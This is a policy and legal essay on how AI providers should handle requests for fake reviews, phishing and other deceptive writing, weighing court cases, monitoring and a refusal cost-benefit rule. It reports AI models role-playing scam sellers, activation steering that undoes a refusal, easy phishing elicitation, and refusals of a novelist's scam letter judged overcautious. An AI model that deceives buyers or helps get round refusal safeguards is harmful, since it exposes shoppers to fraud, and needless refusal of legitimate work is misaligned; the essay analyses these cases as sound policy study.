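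In 133 conversations, the seller had identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and the buyer still paid. In one of the conversations with Sonnet, the reasoning included "I do intend to deliver", though a language model has no furniture and cannot deliver any. Squire concludes that the models assessed their own honesty rather than the buyer's risk. A model could make the same mistake when asked for a review, since it cannot know whether a claim such as "the dog shed less" is true.

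However, the seller's instructions never said that the furniture did not exist. They told the seller to get the money first and discourage people from picking up the furniture themselves, which is suspicious, but many honest people charge for delivery. The request was therefore partly dual-use. Grok's refusals would have turned away an honest seller too, while Opus's usual answer would have let an honest seller give away the furniture and still collect the delivery fee.

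The 61% figure is also weak evidence about human buyers. The models playing the buyers had information that they were in a simulation, and the same model played both sides, so a seller could look skilful because the buyer was gullible.

A provider's record on one kind of deception does not predict its record on another. Meta AI wrote phishing emails in 2025, but it refused to make fake news graphics in a test by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, while ChatGPT and Gemini complied (Zahn 2026, *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*). CORRECTIV warned that other prompts might give different results. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models on academic fraud, in which every model could be used for fabrication or junk science and the Claude versions resisted most.

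### Fake reviews

The evidence on fake reviews is mostly single examples. In 2024, ChatGPT wrote ten openly "fake" restaurant reviews for Consumer Reports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) includes a transcript in which a Qwen model refuses to write 20 fake positive reviews of a phone repair shop and 20 fake negative reviews of its rival. The request comes from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests that developers can train their models to refuse.

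The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran, and its answer to the same request scored 1 on a scale where the refusal had scored 0. Anyone with a copy of the weights can attempt this, so the refusal matters mainly for hosted models.

In a sample answer from *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), the chatbot declines to write fake reviews and offers to suggest honest ways to promote the user's store. For a shop owner who has not thought the matter through, this is better than a bare refusal. But in both examples the user had announced the deception.

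Meng and colleagues showed that shoppers could not tell AI-written reviews from real ones. They had asked OpenAI's o1 to invent memories that would suggest genuine use of the product. The model therefore supplied the same kind of detail as Rytr's review form.

No published test appears to have measured what current models do when asked for a dog shampoo review with no other details. A refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because refusing an honest owner is also a mistake. It would be more useful to count the factual claims each draft adds to what the user supplied, much as Squire counted what happened to the buyer's money.

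### The providers' written rules

The large providers' rules clearly prohibit fraud. Anthropic told Reuters that its usage policy prohibits generating content for "fraudulent activities, schemes, scams, phishing or malware", and an older Anthropic policy also covered scams and phishing. Google said it has policies against using Gemini for "deceptive or fraudulent activities". The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, included the rule "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

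These rules cover both a manufacturer who admits to posing as a customer and someone who wants a text message that appears to come from a bank, so the failures in the tests were failures to apply the rules. Google accepted that some of Gemini's phishing answers broke its policies and said it had added safeguards.

The rules give less guidance when a request has a plausible honest purpose. The 2025 Model Spec instructed models to transform certain restricted material, such as sensitive personal data, on request if the user supplied it. Fraud came under the separate rule on illicit behaviour, so this permission does not seem to cover a manufacturer who dictates a false review and wants only the grammar fixed.

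OpenAI does not train its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that training them that way would put the company in the position of judging morality very broadly. Under OpenAI's approach, a general worry that the internet has too many reviews would not justify refusing to draft one.

Anthropic deals with some dual-use work by checking who the user is. Under its *Usage Policy*, people in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences may be able to apply for access with adjusted safeguards. An application process is reasonable for a security company, but too much trouble for someone who wants help with a shampoo review.

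### Training on the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has tried to make its models' responses depend less on how a request sounds. It trained its earlier models to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious.

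Their alternative, safe completion, trains the model on the safety of its answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the operational details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. It then produces its own answers, which a grading system scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*). The reward is the product of the two:

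*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer that does everything the user wanted scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns no reward. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe partial answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that is still safe. A good alternative counts as helpful even if the user did not ask for it.

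At the same time, OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to focus mainly on whether an answer would give "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to causing harm. A model should still refuse a user who clearly states a harmful purpose, even if it would give the same general information to anyone else.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because those models differ in many other ways, a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training is more informative. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful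 in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The safe-completion model did slightly worse than the other model in the matched pair on automated grading of malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though its extra failures were probably less severe. Reuters reporters also had little trouble getting phishing emails from GPT-5.

Safe completion works best when the model can leave out the harmful details, as with explosives. It works less well for deceptive writing because, as Heiding and Lermen note, a malicious message and a legitimate one can be identical. A grader who sees only the request and the answer cannot check who will post a shampoo review or whether the dog it describes exists.

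A chatbot can also give a partial answer when asked for a review. It can ask what the pet owner noticed, or leave gaps for the owner to fill in, instead of inventing a result such as a shinier coat. An honest owner then has to write only a sentence or two, and any false result comes from the user.

Other researchers have worked on how models refuse, without changing which requests they refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards explaining why it will not help and offering constructive alternatives.

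### What providers can see, and what they do about it

Dave Willner, who once led OpenAI's trust and safety team, told Reuters that chatbots generally check a request in three steps. Filters screen it before it reaches the model, the model's training may lead it to refuse, and more filters screen the answer. All three can miss a fraud made up of ordinary requests.

Real scammers often make requests that look harmless on their own. Three people forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia said they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and reply to victims' questions. No provider could refuse to translate friendly messages. The evidence of fraud is in the series of requests, and models do not detect it reliably. In one run of the UK institute's test, a model refused to answer a question because the progression of questions suggested malicious intent, but in another run it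 answered the same question with technical details.

A company that runs the model can also look at the customer's account. It can limit how much one customer generates, as Consumer Reports wanted Rytr to do, without judging individual drafts. Anthropic says it may suspend or end a customer's access, and ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Psychological Manipulation and Harmful Content*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, lists slowing down an account as another option.

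Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught and banned scammers using Claude for phishing. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said the company sees people using Claude to make their messages more believable, and sees AI used throughout the cycle of a fraud. OpenAI says its investigators look for abuse and cut off violators, and it has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, according to Heiding and Lermen.

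Providers can therefore sometimes work out what a customer is doing, which could give them reason to know of a violation. But these reports count only the accounts that the companies caught, so they cannot show what share of the fraud went undetected. OpenAI's forty networks also may not all have been running scams.

A company can also change its rules because of what it finds. In September 2025, Anthropic added a section on malicious computer and network activity to its usage policy. *Usage policy update* cites Anthropic's first threat intelligence report as a reason.

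A banned customer can move to another model. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek and Kimi, which were among the most willing sellers in the furniture test. Squire ran both on other companies' computers, where the models' developers couldn't see how they were used.

Heiding and Lermen think governments should consider requiring this kind of monitoring and imposing civil liability for losses that result from inadequate safeguards. Lawmakers have so far mostly targeted the fraudsters. For example, a Texas law cited by Reuters makes it a crime to use AI-generated media or phishing messages in financial scams but does not hold the AI companies liable.

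### What refusals cost honest users

Stricter refusals would stop some fraud, but they would also turn away people with good reasons for asking. In the 2025 tests, Claude and Gemini consistently refused to write a scam email for a novel, so they would have refused a real novelist too. Willner said that safeguards often reject legitimate requests and miss bad ones, and that companies balance these two errors partly to keep their products competitive. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

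OpenAI's experiments give some idea of how much refusal training reduces the help that honest users get. In the matched comparison, replacing refusal training with safe completion made answers to benign and dual-use prompts only slightly more helpful. The biggest gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on prompts that the grader had classed as malicious. This suggests that refusal training had made answers to plainly innocent requests only a little less helpful. But Yuan and colleagues say their grader tended to class ambiguous prompts as malicious, so some of the requests that gained most may have been honest.

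They also tried 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that looked dangerous. The safe-completion model was as safe as the one trained to refuse and about half a point more helpful, so some of the refusing model's caution did not make it safer.

None of these figures covers reviews, where the harm from refusing depends on how many honest customers want help writing them. Italy temporarily restricted ChatGPT, and *Hotel reviews changed when ChatGPT became available, study of Italian ban finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Weilong Gu and Martin Spann compared TripAdvisor reviews of 1,930 Italian hotels with reviews of 2,979 hotels in four countries without the restriction. They found that access to ChatGPT was associated with changes in the reviews, so some of the people posting them were probably using it. A chatbot that refused to write reviews would have taken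 away something useful if those people were guests, but would have prevented some fakes if they were hotel owners posing as guests. A change in the reviews' text does not by itself show which they were.

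## What the cases have in common, and which writing requests a model should refuse

The court cases offer some help to a provider that wants to stop fraud without turning away honest users. Their outcomes depend mostly on five facts: whether the product has honest uses, whether the supplier promoted the unlawful use, whether it knew of a particular wrong, whether it wrote the false or unlawful content, and whether it kept any control after supplying the product.

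| Case | Honest uses | Promoted the unlawful use | Knew of a particular wrong | Wrote the content | Kept control | Result and deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Winsted*, wool labels | None for the false labels | Only through the labels | Not considered | Yes | No | Liable: it wrote the labels |
| *Peerless*, punchboards | Only cash gambling | Sometimes supplied prize legends | Not required | Rarely | No | Liable: design and main use |
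| *Waltham*, clock licence | Possible | No | Yes, from complaints | Supplied the name, not the advertisements | Yes | Liable: it supplied a misleading name and ignored complaints |
| *Direct Sales*, morphine | Yes | Yes, with discounts and sales pressure | Yes, from one doctor's huge orders | No | Could stop selling | Convicted: knowledge plus encouragement |
| *Inwood*, drug capsules | Yes | No, the trial judge found | No, the trial judge found | No | Could stop supplying | Ruling against the makers reversed: the trial judge's findings stood |
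| *Sony*, Betamax | Many | No | No | No | No | Not liable: honest uses |
| *Grokster*, file sharing | About a tenth of the files | Yes | Not of particular copies | No | Little | Could be liable: promotion |
| *Neovi*, printed checks | Some | No | Many complaints | Made checks from users' details | Yes | Liable: predictable harm, little benefit |
| *Cox*, internet access | Many | No | Yes, by connection but not by person | No | Could only cut off the line | Not liable: honest uses, no encouragement |
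| *Nazemian*, NVIDIA's scripts | None, as alleged | Yes, by writing the scripts, as alleged | No customer named | Chose the files to copy | Only over its own tools | Case continues: the scripts' single purpose |
| GEMA v. OpenAI, lyrics | Many | No | Knew that models could memorise | Yes | Yes | Liable, under appeal: it determined the words |
| Rytr, the 2025 order | Yes, in the FTC's view | Not for fake reviews | Not alleged | Yes, in drafts | Yes | Order withdrawn: honest uses, no allegation of knowledge |

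A supplier risks liability under almost every rule if its product has no real honest use or if it promotes the dishonest one. A company's own conduct can also count against it. Loeb & Loeb note that the judge in *Nazemian* found more than general awareness of infringement, because NVIDIA had allegedly trained its own models on the same dataset before giving customers the scripts.

The rules conflict when a supplier provides a useful product to a customer it knows is dishonest. A supplier that continues to do so is liable under *Inwood* but not under *Cox*. Aiding-and-abetting law falls between them, since a court can sometimes infer intent from very specific knowledge.

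*Neovi* and *Inwood* also differ on misuse that a supplier can predict without knowing who will commit it. *Neovi* allows liability for predictable fraud, whereas *Inwood* rejects foreseeability as a standard. The unfairness test partly offsets this difference by weighing the product's benefits, which *Inwood* does not do.

Authorship was decisive in *Winsted* and the Munich lyrics case, but the FTC gave it almost no weight when it withdrew the Rytr order.

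The last two rows of the table concern hosted tools that write text. A general-purpose model has as many honest uses as the Betamax, and its provider usually promotes only those uses. But when someone uses the model to deceive, it writes the false words itself, as Winsted did, and the provider can stop serving that customer, as Waltham could. No American court appears to have decided a deception case with this combination of facts. The Munich case was about copyright, and the Rytr case never reached a court.

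### How a hosted model differs from a recorder or an internet line

The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Cox knew little about its customers and could do little to control them. Sony had even less contact with its buyers.

Customers tell a hosted model what they want written, and sometimes why. The model then writes the text, so its supplier contributes much more than the supplier of a wire or a blank tape does. The model can also refuse one request and fulfil the next, whereas Cox could only cut off a whole household or hospital. A chatbot that declines to invent fifty customers for a shop can still help the shop with its accounts.

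These differences are a good reason to expect more of the model's provider. Refusing harms its customers less, the provider has better information, and without its help the deceiver would have to do more of the work. A provider that charges by use also earns more from each bad request. In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Judge Eumi Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied partly on that kind of payment in letting music publishers proceed with a claim of vicarious infringement against Anthropic. The publishers alleged that Anthropic was paid each time a user asked for their lyrics and again each time its model generated them. The similar claim against Cox had failed because its subscribers paid a flat fee.

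Lyons takes the opposite view, reading *Cox* as protecting online services even when a continuing relationship would let the provider monitor and control misuse. Lyons thinks AI developers are unlikely to face contributory liability for what users independently choose to generate. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) likewise predicts profound implications for generative AI companies.

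There are also practical objections. A provider can see a user's purpose only if the user states it, and can't tell from a request whether the dog it describes exists. Inspecting requests more closely would mean reading confidential medical and legal drafts as well as fake reviews. And models don't refuse consistently, as the phishing tests showed, so a rule that punished every lapse would make providers liable for chance failures.

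On balance, the differences justify a fairly narrow duty. A provider can reasonably be held responsible for what its model adds unasked, and for what the model does after a user openly states a deceptive purpose. The provider is much less able to know or find out the intentions of a user who doesn't state a purpose. A duty to take reasonable precautions would therefore fit the provider's position better than liability for each bad draft.

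### Does looking for misuse create liability?

The strongest objection to making providers look for misuse is that looking gives them the knowledge that makes them liable. The publishers' suit against Anthropic is a good example. Lee had dismissed their first attempt at the secondary claims in March 2025. They returned with allegations about Anthropic's guardrails, the safeguards that limit what its model, Claude, will produce:

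- Anthropic had adopted guardrails after detecting specific cases in which Claude reproduced lyrics.
- It had collected users' prompts and Claude's answers in order to improve them.
- It received a notice whenever a prompt for lyrics triggered one.
- It had studied how users got around them and when they failed.

Lee inferred from these allegations that Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements. Anthropic replied that the allegations were "not true", but she had to accept them at that stage. The publishers would have had much less basis for alleging that a company with no guardrails had such knowledge.

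Lee was applying the law before *Cox*, when specific knowledge and a failure to take simple measures could be enough. In a second suit, Concord Music, one of the publishers, has since moved the contributory claim from Anthropic to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, probably to focus on what they intended, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court’s decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World also reported that Lee held a nearly five-hour summary judgment hearing in the first suit in October 2026.

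OpenAI faces a far graver version of the problem. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs in the resulting lawsuits say OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account the year before. Courthouse News Service reported their allegations that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk and suggested contacting the police, but the company's leaders refused and only banned the account. She then opened another account. Fortune (2026) reported that the first claim alleged OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of her plans.

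These suits concern violence and a failure to warn, so they differ greatly from a case about shampoo reviews, but they show how a company's own monitoring can supply the evidence against it. They also show the limits of the objection, because the plaintiffs complain mainly about what OpenAI did after its monitoring had worked. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for failing to report the account.

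Monitoring can also help a defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court cited Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as signs that the company had discouraged infringement. Holland & Knight (2026) concluded that responsible governance still matters after the ruling. Frankfurt Kurnit sees the same contrast in the photographer's case against Twitter.

The legal risk a provider takes by checking how customers use its tool depends on the rule. The risk is greatest under a rule like the one in *Tiffany*, which requires knowledge of particular violations, because a provider that never checks can escape liability unless it is deliberately avoiding the truth. *Cox* removes most of the risk, since knowledge alone does not make a supplier liable. Under *Inwood*, unopened logs might already give the provider reason to know, so not checking protects it less. *Inwood* also covers only a supplier that continues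 to supply the customer, so a company that finds a fraudster and closes the account has a good defense, at least for what happens afterwards.

A legislature could reduce the problem by making liability depend on what a provider does after it learns of a fraud, and by giving the provider a reasonable time to act. The copyright safe harbour offered internet providers roughly these terms. A similar rule for deception would need to protect companies that investigate honestly but sometimes reach the wrong conclusion.

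Large providers already look for deceptive customers, whatever the legal risk. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers several kinds of breach, including use in places where the service isn't allowed, so it doesn't measure fraud. OpenAI has banned romance scammers and people posing as law firms, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Neither company could now plausibly claim that it has no way to find deceptive customers.

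### Deployers and downloadable weights

A deployer usually knows more about a product's purpose than the provider does, because it designed the product, wrote the advertising and chose the customers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model to behave, says that deployers take on responsibility for appropriate use when they accept the company's usage policy. That agreement allocates responsibility between the two companies, but it does not bind the FTC or a deceived shopper.

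In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor compared the regional companies that resold Cox's connections with the distributors in the gun case, since Cox did not control them either. The provider of a hosted model has more evidence of how its customers use it, because a deployer normally gives the model standing instructions that accompany its users' requests. If those instructions are to write as a different satisfied customer each time, anyone at the provider who reads them has better evidence of wrongdoing than Mexico could offer about any gun dealer.

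A provider can also misjudge an honest deployer. Suppose a shop checks that reviewers bought the product, has them fill in a form, and sends the model short notes to polish. To the provider, thousands of shampoo reviews from one account could look much like the work of Rytr's heaviest users. Volume is therefore weaker evidence against a deployer than against an individual, and the provider should ask how the product works before cutting off access.

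Downloadable weights are closer to the Betamax, because the developer loses control once someone has a copy. The developer should therefore be responsible mainly for what it decides before release: its advertising, any narrow features it includes, and how it trains the model to behave by default.

A downloaded model still composes the words, which complicates the comparison. The Munich court's reasoning might make a developer responsible for a song its model had memorised, wherever the model runs. That reasoning is harder to extend to an invented review, because the developer neither sees the draft nor presents it to buyers. Training the model to ask for facts is still worthwhile because many users won't bother to undo it, though they can. If another company hosts the weights, the law should treat it like any other hosted provider.

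### A simple balancing rule

None of these rules establishes how a model should respond to the words "this product" and "dog shampoo". A useful starting point is the exercise in Anthropic's constitution in which Claude imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message and chooses the best response to all of them, because its answer works more like a policy than an individual decision.

Let *p* be the share of senders who mean to deceive, *H* the harm that the model's help adds for each of them, and *B* the benefit to each honest sender. The model should refuse when

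*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

This is equivalent to refusing when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the added harm is three times the benefit, the model should refuse when more than a quarter of senders are deceivers.

*H* counts only the difference the model makes. The model saves a fluent liar a minute or two on one fake review, but it may help someone who writes to strangers in a foreign language much more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT for messages that might be more engaging than traditional scams and less obviously the work of non-native speakers.

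The rule works better when it is used to compare several possible responses, not just writing and refusing. The numbers below are invented for an example in which 300 of 1,000 people who ask for a dog shampoo review mean to deceive.

| Response | Benefit per honest user | Added harm per deceiver | Total benefit | Total harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, inventing the details | 2 | 6 | 1,400 | 1,800 | −400 |
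| Ask what the user noticed, then write | 1.8 | 2 | 1,260 | 600 | +660 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, asking for the details is better than refusing, and refusing is better than inventing them. The question takes an honest owner a few seconds to answer, while a liar has to make up the results himself. Asking stops being beneficial only when more than about 47% of senders are deceivers.

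The weakest part of the rule is *p*, which nobody has measured for any kind of review request. *p* also changes with the policy. If a model helps everyone who claims to be testing a fraud detector, more fraudsters will make that claim.

*H* can also mislead. Each provider can argue that its own help adds almost nothing because a refused user would go to a competitor. If every provider reasons that way, none refuses, although a common policy might have prevented much harm. Anthropic counts free availability in favour of answering, but it still wants Claude to hesitate over plainly harmful requests even when the user could find the answer elsewhere.

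Averages are also a poor guide to extreme harm. Anthropic says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse them, and fulfil others even if most users have bad intentions. The formula can produce both results, but only if someone puts a sensible value on a catastrophe. The harm from fake reviews is easier to value because the usual loss is money, but shoppers bear that loss while the person using the model gets the benefit, and the formula treats the two as interchangeable.

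Finally, the rule is about everyone who sends similar requests. Once a manufacturer admits that he is posing as a customer, *p* for his request is close to 1, and the honest people in that group no longer matter. In Anthropic's example, it is fine to tell someone how to whittle a knife, but not if he asks how to whittle one in order to kill his sister.

The formula resembles the unfairness test, but a court would also ask whether the injury was substantial and whether consumers could reasonably avoid it.

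### Eight requests

The table applies to hosted models and, where the user is dishonest, to cases in which the deception actually takes place. The middle column covers American law. The last column is a judgment about good practice, which the law mostly leaves to the provider.

| Request | Is the provider likely to be liable? | What a careful provider may choose |
|---|---|---|
| A review from the user's own facts | No, even if the user lied | Write |
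| A review with no facts | No, for a single request | Ask, or leave gaps |
| Fifty reviews in different customers' voices | Possibly, if it has reason to know; not under *Cox* | Refuse |
| The same fifty, to test a fraud detector | No, if the explanation is believable | Write with changes |
| A phishing sample for staff training | No, if the explanation is believable | Write with changes |
| A swindler's letter in a novel | No | Write |
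| A ghostwritten cover letter | No, unless it knows of a serious lie | Write from the applicant's facts |
| A deployer's testimonial generator | Depends on the design and on what the provider learns | Ask how it works, and refuse if it invents customers |

A dog owner asks a model to write a shampoo review from her own experience. She says that she used it for a month, that her dog shed less and that the smell was too strong. The model should write the review and keep all three points, without turning "shed less" into "stopped shedding" or dropping the complaint about the smell. The provider can't know whether she really has a dog. According to Anthropic's constitution, someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm. The main legal doubt is whether a court would read "creating" very broadly in the FTC's rule against creating fake reviews.

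A single request for a review, with no facts supplied, gives the provider no reason to know of a violation, and the FTC has not treated an editable draft as inherently deceptive since its 2025 Rytr order. The provider still has a good reason not to let its model make up results. Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does uninstructed than for what a user requests, and nobody asked for the line about shedding. The model can ask what the owner noticed or write a draft with a marked gap such as "[what changed after you used it]". If the user answers "just make something up", the model can offer obvious placeholder text for a web page, but not a finished review.

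A shop that asks a model for fifty reviews in different customers' voices can't truthfully present them as customers' experiences, because the model would have imagined them. Under Ferguson's test or *Inwood*, the request may give the provider reason to know that the reviews will be used to deceive. *Tiffany* and *Cox* protect providers more, and in an aiding-and-abetting case the provider could argue that no employee had read the request. The law therefore doesn't clearly require a refusal, but the model should refuse because the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 95% of senders are deceivers, each honest sender gains 10 points, and each usable set of reviews adds 40 points of harm when a deceiver receives it. The expected harm per request is then 38 points, and the expected benefit is 0.5.

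Anthropic's customers have also agreed to a usage policy that prohibits fake reviews as a deceptive practice. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives the current policy's effective date as November 12, 2026. The model can offer to write a message inviting real customers to leave reviews. A determined user may instead ask for the fake ones one at a time, which only a check on the whole account is likely to catch.

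Someone might ask for the same fifty reviews to test a fraud detector. This can be honest work. Meng and colleagues had to generate convincing fakes to show that shoppers don't recognise them, and nobody is deceived if the reviews never leave the laboratory. But the explanation is easy to invent. If 40% of the people who give it are lying and the other numbers stay the same, the expected harm is 16 and the benefit 6, so the model should not write the set as requested.

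The model could write the reviews about an invented brand, with ingredients and features that no real product has, and label each one as synthetic. A fraudster could remove the labels and replace the brand name in seconds, but would have to rewrite the details. If that reduces the added harm from 40 points to 10, the expected harm falls to 4, and writing the reviews becomes better than refusing unless more than half of the people giving the explanation are lying.

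The changes would spoil some research, including a study that needs reviews of real products. A verification programme like the one Anthropic runs for cybersecurity could give established researchers fuller access.

Companies routinely send practice phishing emails to train their own employees. A provider that believes a plausible request for such an email isn't knowingly helping a fraud, and the British offence of supplying articles for fraud also requires knowledge or intent. Anthropic's policy prohibits generating content for phishing, and that clause has no express exception for training. However, the policy prohibits phishing as a fraudulent practice, and a staff exercise isn't fraudulent.

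When asked for a sample scam message for a lesson, the model can use a fictional company, leave out any working link and add notes on the warning signs. A live exercise needs a more realistic message, which is better left to a security company whose identity the provider has checked. The model should refuse to write a message that poses as a real bank and is meant for a list of elderly customers, whatever the stated purpose.

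**A swindler's letter in a novel.** Readers know the letter is fictional, so it is unlikely to mislead anyone, and the writer has strong free-speech protection. The model should write a convincing letter, because an unconvincing one would weaken the plot. Claude and Gemini refused such a request in 2025, which was probably too cautious. But fiction can be a cover for real fraud, as Anthropic's constitution recognises, so the model should also consider what the user asks for next. A novelist may ask how the victim feels when she reads the letter, but someone who asks for twelve subject lines and a version for each age group probably wants them for something other than a novel.

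An employer expects the applicant to vouch for a cover letter, but not necessarily to have written it without help. A model asked to write one should use the applicant's real experience, ask for anything important that is missing, and not invent a degree. A lie about qualifications could be fraud, but it usually has little to do with Section 5, which the FTC uses mainly to protect consumers.

Anthropic's policy sensibly prohibits misrepresenting professional credentials, but it also prohibits submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". Read literally, that could cover any applicant who doesn't mention AI help. The words appear beside a ban on plagiarism, so they are probably aimed at coursework and similar writing that authors are supposed to do themselves. If an employer has its own rule against AI help, the provider won't know unless the applicant mentions it.

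**A deployer's testimonial generator** is a purpose-built feature, so a court should consider it separately from the underlying model's other uses. The deployer is in roughly Rytr's position. The provider is one step further removed, but it may see the deployer's standing instructions and can withdraw access. If the deployer instructs the model to invent customers, the feature has hardly any honest use, and a provider that reads those instructions and continues to serve the deployer takes a real legal risk. Anthropic prohibits customers from building or selling tools designed for deceptive campaigns, so it would also have contractual grounds to stop serving the deployer.

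Many testimonial generators could be respectable. A good one would collect a real customer's answers, use only those, show the customer the draft and publish it only with their approval. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether a deployer's instruction makes sense for a legitimately operating business, and these steps all do. The same test applies earlier, when a developer asks the model to write the generator's code. The model can then suggest required fields for the customer's experience and a limit on the number of drafts.
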